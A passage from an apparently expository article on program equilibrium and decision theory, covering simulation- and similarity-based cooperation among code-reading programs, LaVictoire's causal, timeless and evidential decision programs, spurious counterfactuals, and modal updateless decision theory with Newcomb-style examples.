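which is better than 10. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for programs of this design.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based programs can achieve it either. Their proof covers all programs that use the other players' code only by running it, on the players' own programs or on other simulation-based programs. It also assumes that nobody submits a program that deliberately runs forever as a punishment. The argument is about how deeply the simulations are nested:

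1. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾. Pirate 1 switches to a version that defects whenever its depth is at least *t*.
2. The other programs have to run this program inside their own, so they can detect the defection only from a depth of *t* + 1 or more.
3. Punishing pirate 1 by defecting fails, because ¾ × 14 is already more than 10. Hiring lawyers costs pirate 1 only 1 piece of gold, whereas an unpunished defection gains 4. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2's program must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least ¾.
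4. Pirate 2 could then defect from depth *t* + 1 on. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they compare texts. Every copy is certain to detect that pirate 1 has submitted something else, and can rely on the others to detect it too. Simulation works even when programs are worded differently, but it tests only samples of their behaviour.

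The folk theorem holds without shared random numbers in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, and so is the one in which player 1 can move 3 points between the others. In that game, either of players 2 and 3 gains 5 points by defecting, but loses 3 when player 1 punishes them and 3 more when the other player stops cooperating. The punishments don't have to happen together to be effective, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below one sixth.

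Simulating an opponent's program more than once can also help. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 expects (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), which is $2.25 when *q* is a quarter, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program requires two fair runs, player 2 expects (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is never more than $2. Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair without running player 1's program, but if it did simulate player 1's program, the runs could multiply again.

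### Programs that see only how similar they are

All of these programs can at least run the opponent's full code. In 2023 Oesterheld and four co-authors studied similarity-based cooperation. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives only a single number that measures how similar it is to its opponent, and uses that number to choose a probability of cooperating.

For example, let 0 mean that two programs are identical, and suppose that both players submit "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1". The programs receive a 0 and cooperate. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on how the difference is calculated. If every program that would defect here differs from the original by more than 0.1, the opponent will defect against a player who switches to one, and that player will earn at most 1. If some defecting program differs by only 0.05, a player can submit it and earn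 3.

This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, but here CDT can recommend cooperation too, because the number depends on what you submit.

### Deviations that the opponent can't detect

Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general model of partial transparency. Players choose programs from a finite set, and each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program in the set. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the players have full transparency. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, it reveals nothing, and each player is in effect choosing a move in the original game.

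In this model, a version of DupocBot acts on uncertain beliefs by adding up the probabilities of the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it if they were certain of its identity. It cooperates if the total is at least α, called its caution. Suppose its belief gives probability 0.6 to a program that passes this test and 0.4 to DefectBot. It then cooperates if its caution is 0.5 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can be exploited, because it may cooperate when the actual opponent is DefectBot.

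Duclaux and colleagues ask how much players have to reveal before they can cooperate. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every act, some replacement program performs that act on that belief and gives the opponent's program exactly the same belief as the original did.

**If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game in which neither player randomises over acts.**

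The proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which your program plays *a* and the opponent's plays *b*. Suppose that some other act *x* would give you more against *b*.
2. Replace your program with one that plays *x* on the belief you receive and looks the same to your opponent.
3. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*. The opponent's program hasn't changed, so your belief hasn't changed either, and your new program plays *x*.
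4. You have gained by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium. So *a* is a best reply to *b*, and by the same argument *b* is a best reply to *a*.
5. Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium of the original game and let each player submit a program that always plays its part. Neither program responds to the other, so nobody can gain by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Full transparency avoids the problem because replacing a program always changes what the opponent's program receives. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs doesn't avoid it, since a player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish the real match from a test. Players could also deviate undetected if they could show one program and run another.

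### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem leaves open what happens when players can detect some deviations but not others. Duclaux and colleagues investigated this by computing equilibria for a set of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents, including TitForTatBot and OBot. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

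The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.48 means that the signal supplies about 1.44 bits. The beliefs give more probability to programs similar to the true opponent. One version of the experiment measures similarity by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other compares the structure of their code.

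The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signal about behaviour | Signal about code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change is sudden. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible. With a caution of 1, full cooperation requires full transparency. Any weaker signal in these experiments leaves some probability that the opponent is DefectBot, so the cautious version of DupocBot can never be certain of cooperation.

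Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated which equilibrium a population of programs would reach if the more successful programs became more common. At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling, with mutual cooperation in about a fifth of matches.

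The exact thresholds are tentative because they come from one set of eight programs, and the outcomes of two pairings depend on the unsolved bounded consistency problem. The table assumes that DupocBot can't find the proofs it needs there. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at high caution it also occurs in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

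The two columns of the table also show that equally informative signals can have different effects. A signal can remove most of the uncertainty without making cooperation possible. Suppose that the eight programs form four pairs, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, whose members always make opposite moves when given the same belief. If the signal reveals the pair but not which of the two programs it is, it supplies two of the three bits, a transparency level of 0.67. But each player can switch to the partner program without changing what the opponent's program receives, so by the theorem, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome if neither player randomises over programs.

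## Writing causal, evidential and timeless decision theory as programs

LaVictoire's 2012 sequence, *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis*, builds programs for the imaginary contest that choose their moves by comparing payoffs, which CliqueBot, FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot don't use.

Call your program *X* and the opponent's program *Y*. Since *Y* reads *X*'s code before it acts, your payoff is

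*U*(act of *X*, act of *Y* on reading *X*).

*X* appears twice in this expression. To evaluate a different act, CDT's program replaces only the first *X*, while the timeless program replaces both.

Each program contains an inference module, a subroutine that takes a statement about the programs or the game and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It never returns a wrong answer. A theorem prover that gives up after a fixed time could serve as the module. Every module must sometimes return "unknown", because someone can always write a program that runs the module on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the module predicts. All the theories can use the same module, but they use it to answer different questions.

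### Naive decision theory

The most obvious program assumes each act in turn and deduces what would follow:

```
1  for each act x:
2      try to deduce a statement "if I output x, my payoff is u"
3  if this worked for every act:
4      output the act with the highest u
5  else:
6      play a Nash equilibrium
```

LaVictoire calls this naive decision theory. It can fail even without an opponent. Suppose the program gets $1 for act *a* and $10 for act *b*. It should deduce these two payoffs and output *b*, but it could also deduce the following:

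1. I output *a*.
2. If I output *a*, I get $1.
3. If I output *b*, I get $0.

It then outputs *a*, because $1 is more than $0. All three statements are true. Statement 3 is true because the program doesn't output *b*, and in classical logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An "if" statement about an act that is true only because the agent doesn't take that act is called a spurious counterfactual. The program can't make this mistake about the act it chooses, because a true "if" statement with a true first half must also have a true second half.

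*Spurious Counterfactuals* points out that proofs of statements like statement 1 are usually self-fulfilling because of Löb's theorem. Suppose the inference module first looks for a proof that the program outputs *a*, returns statements 2 and 3 if it finds one, and otherwise looks for non-spurious answers. A proof that the program outputs *a* would therefore make the program output *a*, and PA can prove this from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the program outputs *a*, so the module finds the proof and the program takes the $1.

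### Three repairs that don't work

Forbidding the module to deduce anything about the program's own output would not reliably prevent spurious counterfactuals, because a program can refer to itself indirectly. A sentence that looks like ordinary arithmetic may describe the program under some other numbering of programs, and no module can recognise every such numbering. The module could therefore derive a spurious counterfactual from such a sentence without detecting that the sentence is about the program.

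Genuine proofs seem simpler than spurious ones, but whether the module finds them first depends on the order of its search. Vladimir Slepnev proved that someone can write a module that never returns a false statement but still acts on a spurious proof. A LessWrong user called gRR proved that the game's code can cause the same mistake in a program whose module is good. In a contest, anyone who sees your code in advance could exploit this by writing an opponent that triggers spurious counterfactuals about every act except the one that suits them.

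A third repair is to have the program deduce only statements of the form "if I output *x*, the opponent outputs *y*", and then look up the payoff. LaVictoire couldn't find a way for an opponent to exploit this version in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But someone has to supply the payoffs, because the program can't safely deduce them from the game's code. Spurious counterfactuals about the opponent could still make the program two-box in Newcomb's problem or defect against its own copy.

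### Causal decision theory

The way out is to stop assuming anything about the program's output. The program instead takes the game's code, deletes the places where it calls *X* and *Y*, and writes in particular acts. What remains is a calculation with a definite answer. In the example above, writing in *a* gives $1 and writing in *b* gives $10, whatever the program goes on to do. LaVictoire calls this substitution and uses it to write CDT:

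```
1  for each pair of acts x, y:
2      write x and y into the game's code and compute U(x, y)
3  try to deduce Y's act on reading my code
4  if it is y:
5      output the act x with the highest U(x, y)
6  else:
7      play a Nash equilibrium
```

When this program considers an act *x*, it evaluates *U*(*x*, act of *Y* on reading *X*). The program is causal because it replaces its own act in the game while *Y* still reads its real code, so *Y*'s act stays fixed. *Y* may be trying to predict *X*, which creates a loop, but the loop is harmless because *Y* really will perform any act the module deduces for it.

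In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lines 5 and 7 both lead the program to defect, because defecting strictly dominates cooperating. For the same reason, the program always two-boxes.

LaVictoire also says that no opponent can exploit this program, in the sense that an opponent out for its own payoff will leave *X* with at least the value of *X*'s worst Nash equilibrium. That isn't true in general, as this game shows (*X*'s payoff is first):

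| | *Y* plays left | *Y* plays right |
|---|---|---|
| ***X* plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| ***X* plays bottom** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

*Y* does better by playing left whatever *X* does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, where each player gets 2. But *Y*'s author can submit a program that always plays right. The CDT program deduces this and plays bottom, which gives *X* 1 instead of 0 and gives *Y* 3.

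LaVictoire mentions a more stubborn variant that departs from its default equilibrium only if doing so would give it a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. It plays top against the program that always plays right. *Y* then gets 1, so *Y*'s author would have done better to play left. But if the opponent's program is already fixed, *X* gets 0 by playing top when it could have had 1.

The CDT program also defects against its own copy, which LaVictoire considers clearly a mistake. He patches the program by adding CliqueBot's rule for cooperating with copies, but only in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He calls the result cliquish decision theory and isn't satisfied with it. The patch is an exception for one kind of game and gives no guidance for games with three players.

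### Timeless decision theory

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of the theory, which is to choose as though you controlled the logical output of the computation you carry out. An opponent who predicts you works out that same output, so when a program for the theory considers an action, it has to change both its own act and what the opponent reads.

LaVictoire's first draft does this in the simplest way. For each act *x*, let *A*ₓ be the program that always outputs *x*. The draft deduces what *Y* would do on reading *A*ₓ instead of *X*, and evaluates

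*U*(*x*, act of *Y* on reading *A*ₓ).

The draft then outputs the act with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem, *Y* is the predictor, which fills the opaque box if it can deduce that the program it reads will one-box. *Y* fills the box for the program that always one-boxes and leaves it empty for the program that always two-boxes. The draft therefore assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing, so it one-boxes. No spurious counterfactual can arise, because the draft reasons about what *Y* does with other, simpler programs.

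The draft has three faults:

- It defects against its own copy. The copy defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so cooperating appears to be worth 0 and defecting 1.
- It may one-box for nothing. A predictor may be able to analyse a program that always one-boxes but not the draft itself, which is more complicated. It would then leave the box empty.
- An opponent can exploit it. Suppose *Y* cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else. The draft values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates and gets 0.

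LaVictoire fixes the last two faults with what he calls a sanity check. Before acting, *X* tries to deduce that *Y*, on reading *X*'s actual code, will treat *X* at least as well as *Y* treated the simple program. If *X* can't deduce this, it plays a Nash equilibrium.

To fix the remaining fault, LaVictoire tries out more sophisticated programs in *X*'s place. Each test program has a rule that assigns a reply to every act of the opponent. It tries to deduce the opponent's act and gives the assigned reply, or plays a Nash equilibrium if it can't deduce anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four such rules, and the one that matches the opponent's act is in effect a FairBot. The timeless program then works like this:

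```
1  for each test program A:
2      try to deduce the payoff u that A earns against Y
3  choose the test program with the highest u
4  if I can deduce that its act will earn me at least u
   when Y reads my own code:
5      output its act
6  else:
7      play a Nash equilibrium
```

This table shows what the test programs earn.

| Test program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against the timeless program |
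|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Match the opponent** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Do the opposite** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the timeless program meets its copy, the last column applies. Matching earns the most, so each program plans to cooperate if it passes the check in line 4. Each one passes if it can deduce that the other cooperates. This is the same Löbian circle as between two FairBots, so both cooperate.

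LaVictoire interprets each test program as an offer of the form "if I deduce that you are doing this, I'll do that". The timeless program picks the offer with the highest payoff for itself, checks whether the opponent accepts and, if the opponent does, keeps its side of the deal. It checks only that one offer, so if two such programs pick different deals, neither check succeeds and they fall back on a Nash equilibrium, even if either deal would have given both a higher payoff.

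LaVictoire warns in the post that its main result is flawed as written, though he later found a fix. One difficulty is that the program, like FairBot, can't rule out every possible proof. Vladimir Nesov suggested using an oracle, a sufficient limit on proof length, or a search with no limit, though the last option would leave the program unable to move against many opponents.

Line 2 also requires more than PA. To show that always defecting earns only 1 against FairBot, the module has to prove that FairBot's search fails, which PA can't do. The module can solve this as PrudentBot does, by running the tests in a stronger theory and the final check in PA.

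### Evidential decision theory

LaVictoire's posts contain no evidential program. The version below is a reconstruction from the definition of EDT:

```
1  for each act x:
2      for each act y of the opponent:
3          find P(Y does y | I output x)
4      value of x = sum over y of P(Y does y | I output x) × U(x, y)
5  output the act with the highest value
```

This program makes no substitution. Like naive decision theory, it supposes that its own output is *x* and works out what else would be true, but it uses conditional probability instead of logical "if".

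The trouble is in line 3. By definition,

P(*Y* does *y* | I output *x*) = P(*Y* does *y* and I output *x*) / P(I output *x*).

The program is deterministic, so its output is a mathematical fact. Suppose the module proves that the program outputs *a*. Then "I output *a*" has probability 1 and "I output *b*" has probability 0, so the formula for the value of *b* gives 0/0. Unlike naive decision theory, which gives a wrong answer here, EDT can't assign *b* any value, even if *b* pays $10 and *a* pays $1.

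A simple remedy is to make the program slip, so that it performs the act it intends with probability 1 − ε and the other act with probability ε. Both acts then have positive probability, and in the example EDT correctly values *b* at $10. But with slips, EDT no longer cooperates with a copy of itself. Suppose both programs intend to defect and slip independently. If yours cooperates, that is evidence only that yours slipped, so the other still cooperates with probability ε. Cooperating is worth 2ε and defecting is worth 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If both intend to cooperate, the values are 2 − 2ε and 3 − 2ε. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, as in CDT.

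*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a related confusion. If a sensible professor learned that he had slashed his own car's tyres, he would infer that he had an excellent reason, but that inference gives him no reason to slash them now. The post suggests resolving the problem by giving the agent an explicit pointer to itself.

To cooperate with its copy, the EDT program has to be uncertain about what it will compute rather than about whether it will slip. If it is certain that the two outputs match but hasn't worked out what they are, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. The program must therefore stop its module from working out the answer too soon, which is close to the ban that failed to fix naive decision theory. It also needs a rule for assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations, and the definition of EDT doesn't include one.

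### How the programs play

The table assumes that every inference module is strong enough for its task. For EDT, it also assumes that the program is uncertain of its own output and treats FairBot and the predictor as reliable. The EDT results therefore depend on someone's choice of probabilities, whereas the other results follow from the code.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | FairBot | Newcomb's predictor |
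|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | two-boxes, $1,000 |
| **Cliquish** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 1 | two-boxes, $1,000 |
| **Timeless, first draft** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| **Timeless** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 |
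| **EDT (reconstruction)** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 |

CooperateBot and DefectBot act the same way whatever code they read, so replacing *X* inside them or conditioning on *X*'s act changes nothing. Every program therefore calculates that defecting against them earns one point more than cooperating.

CDT defects against an exact copy of itself because it holds the copy's act fixed. EDT cooperates because its own act is perfect evidence of the copy's act. The cliquish program cooperates because of its special rule. The first draft of the timeless program defects because it tests its copy only on CooperateBot and DefectBot. The full version also tests its copy on the matching program, and so it cooperates.

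FairBot and the predictor present *X* with the same problem. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that *X* cooperates, and the predictor fills the box if it can prove that *X* one-boxes. Both games also rank the four possible payoffs in the same order. CDT takes the opponent's act as given, so it defects and two-boxes. FairBot can't prove that CDT cooperates, and the predictor can't prove that CDT one-boxes, so CDT gets the lower payoff in both games. The cliquish program also defects and two-boxes, because neither opponent is a copy of it.

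Both timeless programs find that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects, so they cooperate. FairBot can prove this from their code, so it cooperates too. EDT cooperates if it assigns a probability above three quarters to FairBot matching its act, and FairBot can follow the calculation and prove that EDT cooperates. The same reasoning makes EDT and the timeless programs one-box in Newcomb's problem, though there EDT only needs to assign a probability slightly above one half to the predictor being right.

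EDT and the timeless program agree in every column, so these five opponents can't distinguish them. The smoking lesion problem would distinguish timeless decision theory from a simple version of EDT, but it involves a lesion rather than an opponent program that reads code.

In his summary of the sequence, LaVictoire promised almost explicit versions of causal, timeless, ambient and updateless decision theory, along with several others. Parts I to III contain programs for the causal and timeless theories and for the naive and cliquish ones that lead up to them, but none for updateless decision theory or its close relative, ambient decision theory.

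### Replacing the algorithm in a graph

One commenter objected that LaVictoire's timeless program receives a world already divided into itself, another agent and the rules of the game. Real situations don't come divided this way. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tries to formalise UDT for an agent that is part of a larger environment. A counterpossible is a "what if" about something logically impossible, such as a fixed algorithm returning a different output.

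Their graphical version starts from the standard formalisation of CDT, which represents the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, you cut the arrows into the node for your act, set that node to the act, and follow the arrows forward to see what changes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, your act and the opponent's act are separate nodes with no arrow between them, so changing your act does not change the opponent's.

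For UDT, we add a node for the algorithm that both players run, with an arrow to each player's act. If you set this node to "cooperate", both players cooperate and you get 2, and if you set it to "defect", you get 1. Altair (2023) also uses graphs of this general kind, called Bayesian networks, to compare EDT and CDT with timeless decision theory in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. He argues that EDT and CDT fail systematically on such problems.

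The agent's choice depends entirely on the graph, and someone has to draw it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Recognising exact copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To work this out, it needs a graph in which the opponent's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance.

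It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's node should affect others. An opponent may base its decision on a rough model of you that doesn't refer to your code. Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for whether that model's output would change if your algorithm returned something different.

### Replacing nothing and searching for proofs

Their other version needs no graph. The environment is itself an algorithm, *E*, that contains the agent, *A*, and computes an outcome. The program looks for proofs about what follows from each act:

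```
1  for each outcome o, from best to worst:
2      for each act a:
3          if PA proves "if A outputs a, then E outputs o":
4              return a
5  return the first act on the list
```

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the program, each copy's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The program first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting would earn 3. There is none, because the copies always act alike. It then looks for a proof that an action would earn 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. The program doesn't need to be given the locations of its copies, because the proof establishes them.

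These are the same "if" statements that make naive decision theory fail, but this program avoids the problem by considering the outcomes from best to worst. Suppose PA proved that the program never performs some act *a*. Then PA would also prove that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The program would find this proof while considering the best outcome, and would return either *a* or another act that provably leads to that outcome. It can't return *a*, since PA would then have proved something false. So either the program gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any of its acts and none of the proofs it finds rely on ruling one out. If *a* yields $1 and *b* yields $10, the program returns *b*.

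The protection disappears when the program evaluates the options of a different agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always outputs Low, in an environment where High earns 3, Med earns 2 and Low earns 1. PA proves that this agent doesn't output Med, so it also proves that Med would earn 3. If the program considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The same error can occur whenever an agent provably doesn't perform some act.

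Like FairBot, the program needs an oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best choice rather than write practical code. A more serious problem is that the program can choose well only if PA proves that an act leads to a particular good outcome. There may be no such proof if other agents in the environment are also searching for proofs about the program. Chance is another problem, because an act may then lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. The program would have to calculate an expected payoff given that *A* outputs *a*, but like the EDT program, it can't do this if *A* doesn't output *a*, because that condition then has probability 0.

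Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later paper on functional decision theory, says that the classic problems can be solved without such a method. It adds that fully specifying the theory will require an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms count as similar.

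## Updateless decision theory in provability logic, and why no program is best

LaVictoire's sequence stops before UDT, but Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching program is a version of that theory. It grew out of models that Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed on LessWrong, in which the whole decision problem is one program and the agent is part of it. These models are precise enough to prove how well the agent does, and also that no program does best on every decision problem.

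### A world that calls the agent

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev writes the world as a program, U, that takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent is a subprogram, A, that U calls wherever the agent's choice matters. A has the source code of both programs. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

```
1  if A() = one-box: opaque box holds 1,000,000
2  else: opaque box holds 0
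3  if A() = one-box: return the opaque box
4  else: return the opaque box + 1,000
```

The call in line 1 is the prediction, and the call in line 3 is the choice. Both calls run the same code, so the prediction is always right.

Unlike LaVictoire's timeless program, A receives only the code of U and has to deduce how its output affects U. If someone rewrites U in an obscure way, A can still do well as long as its proof system proves the two versions equivalent.

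*Controlling constant programs* says that a UDT agent controls programs without parameters, such as U. This sounds odd because U has no input, so its output is as fixed as the sum of 2 and 2. A can't change U's code, but U's output depends logically on A's output, and A can look for proofs of statements such as "if A one-boxes, U returns 1,000,000". A can't run U instead, because U would run A, which would run U again, and so on forever.

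### Doing what you can prove you won't do

Spurious counterfactuals can mislead an agent that searches for such proofs. These are "if" statements that are true only because the agent doesn't perform the act. One of the earlier models searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the world's code determines what that length should be. With no limit, the agent may stop at a spurious proof before it finds a genuine one.

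Slepnev's agent uses the same kind of oracle as FairBot and follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that A doesn't perform some act *a*, perform *a*.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff *u* for each act *a* such that PA proves "if A performs *a*, U returns *u*". If some act has no such proof, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe. Its purpose is to keep PA from ruling out any of A's acts. If PA proved that A doesn't perform *a*, A would perform *a*, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only true sentences, there is no such proof, and A never has to carry out the step.

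The proof that A one-boxes is short:

1. Lines 1 to 4 of U show that one-boxing returns $1,000,000 and two-boxing returns $1,000. PA can prove this without looking at A's code.
2. Suppose PA also proved a spurious statement, such as "if A one-boxes, U returns 42". U can't return both amounts, so PA would prove that A doesn't one-box.
3. The chicken rule makes that impossible, so the agent finds only the genuine payoffs and one-boxes.

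The same argument works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent.

The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't foresee its own choice. Anyone who trusts PA can conclude from the argument that A one-boxes. But PA can't prove this, because it would then also prove that A doesn't two-box, which would make A two-box.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* describes a related agent that doesn't need the oracle. The agent first searches for proofs until it has a payoff for every act. If the longest of these proofs has length *L*, it then looks for a proof that it won't perform some act, up to a much greater length such as 10^*L*. If it finds one, it performs that act. This second search would expose a spurious payoff whose proof relied on ruling out the act.

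Playing chicken is a peculiar way to avoid spurious proofs, but *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen) shows that it is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for at least one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs.

### Modal UDT

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, translated this kind of agent into provability logic. The result is usually called modal UDT. Like Soares and Fallenstein's program, it goes through the outcomes from best to worst, performs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering, and performs a default act if it finds no such proof for any outcome.

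*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn such a program into formulas. Take a world that pays 10 if the agent goes left and 5 if it goes right. Let *l* mean "the agent goes left" and *u* mean "the world pays 10". An agent that goes left if and only if it can prove that this pays 10 gives these equations:

- *l* ↔ □(*l* → *u*)
- *u* ↔ *l*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *l* ↔ □(*l* → *l*). Since *l* → *l* is provable, *l* is true, and the agent goes left and gets 10.

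More acts and outcomes add more equations of the same form. In the agent's equations, every letter is inside a box, because the agent can only reason about the world by proof. The world's equations may contain the agent's acts outside boxes, because the world can run the agent. The fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one result, as it does for a match between modal agents. A computer can find that result, but *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding formulas of this logic is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

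The level-by-level method for modal agents also works here. The table shows it applied to Newcomb's problem, where $1,001,000 is the best conceivable outcome and one-boxing is the first act on the list.

| Level | First "provable" statement | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| **1** | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-box | $1,000 |
| **2 and above** | one-boxing pays $1,000,000 | one-box | $1,000,000 |

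At level 0, where PA proves everything, the agent acts on the first statement it checks and one-boxes. That statement is false there, because one-boxing pays only $1,000,000. At level 1, the agent therefore moves on to the next statement, about two-boxing, which nothing has contradicted yet because the agent didn't two-box at level 0. It two-boxes and gets $1,000, which contradicts this statement too. From level 2 on, it acts on the true statement that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

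Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but levels 0 and 1 have the same effect. The agent performs each act at some imaginary level, so PA can't rule out either act. In other problems modal UDT may prove a spurious counterfactual, but only if it gets the best possible outcome anyway.

These models capture UDT's idea that a choice determines the output of every copy of the agent. But the agent receives no observations, so the models don't test UDT's rule against updating on evidence, which matters in counterfactual mugging.

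### An agent that can predict its predictor

In the coded version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent. Gary Drescher proposed a harder case, "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

Before choosing, the agent works out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it two-boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a program that one-boxes without any reasoning gets $1,000,000.

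*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this exact with two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is stronger than PA and can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor fills the box if and only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent searches for proofs about its payoffs, starting with the best payoff and ending with the worst, as modal UDT does.

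| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length *N* | PA, any length | one-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, up to length *N* | two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent trusts the predictor:

1. The agent's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove what the agent does.
2. ZFC can prove this fact about PA, and also that PA proves only truths. So ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
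3. The agent can therefore prove that if it one-boxes, the box is full and it gets $1,000,000. It can't prove that any act pays more, so it one-boxes.

In the bottom row, the agent simulates the predictor:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays nothing. The agent two-boxes in both cases.
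3. The predictor can find this argument in ZFC, so it proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

So extra reasoning power isn't always harmful. The agent that succeeds has the stronger axioms but can't search long enough to find the prediction by brute force. The agent that fails can find the prediction but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* sets up the same two cases for modal UDT.

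The chicken rule doesn't help here. PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing by proving that the box is empty, which doesn't require proving that the agent won't one-box. One comment on the post suggests that the agent may be right to two-box, since its proof system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay $0 and can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000. The worry seems justified, because an agent that treats the prediction as settled is reasoning like CDT, which UDT was supposed to avoid.

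A predictor with little time causes a different problem. Suppose it runs the agent for *N* steps and assumes the agent will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. Slepnev's oracle agent can one-box in time if *N* is reasonably large, because the oracle answers immediately. An agent that searches for proofs itself by trying every text in order may not finish in time. If *N* is a large number with no short description, the predictor's code contains at least log *N* symbols, and a proof about the world has to include that code. Trying every text of that length takes more than *N* steps.

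### Opponents that punish a particular program

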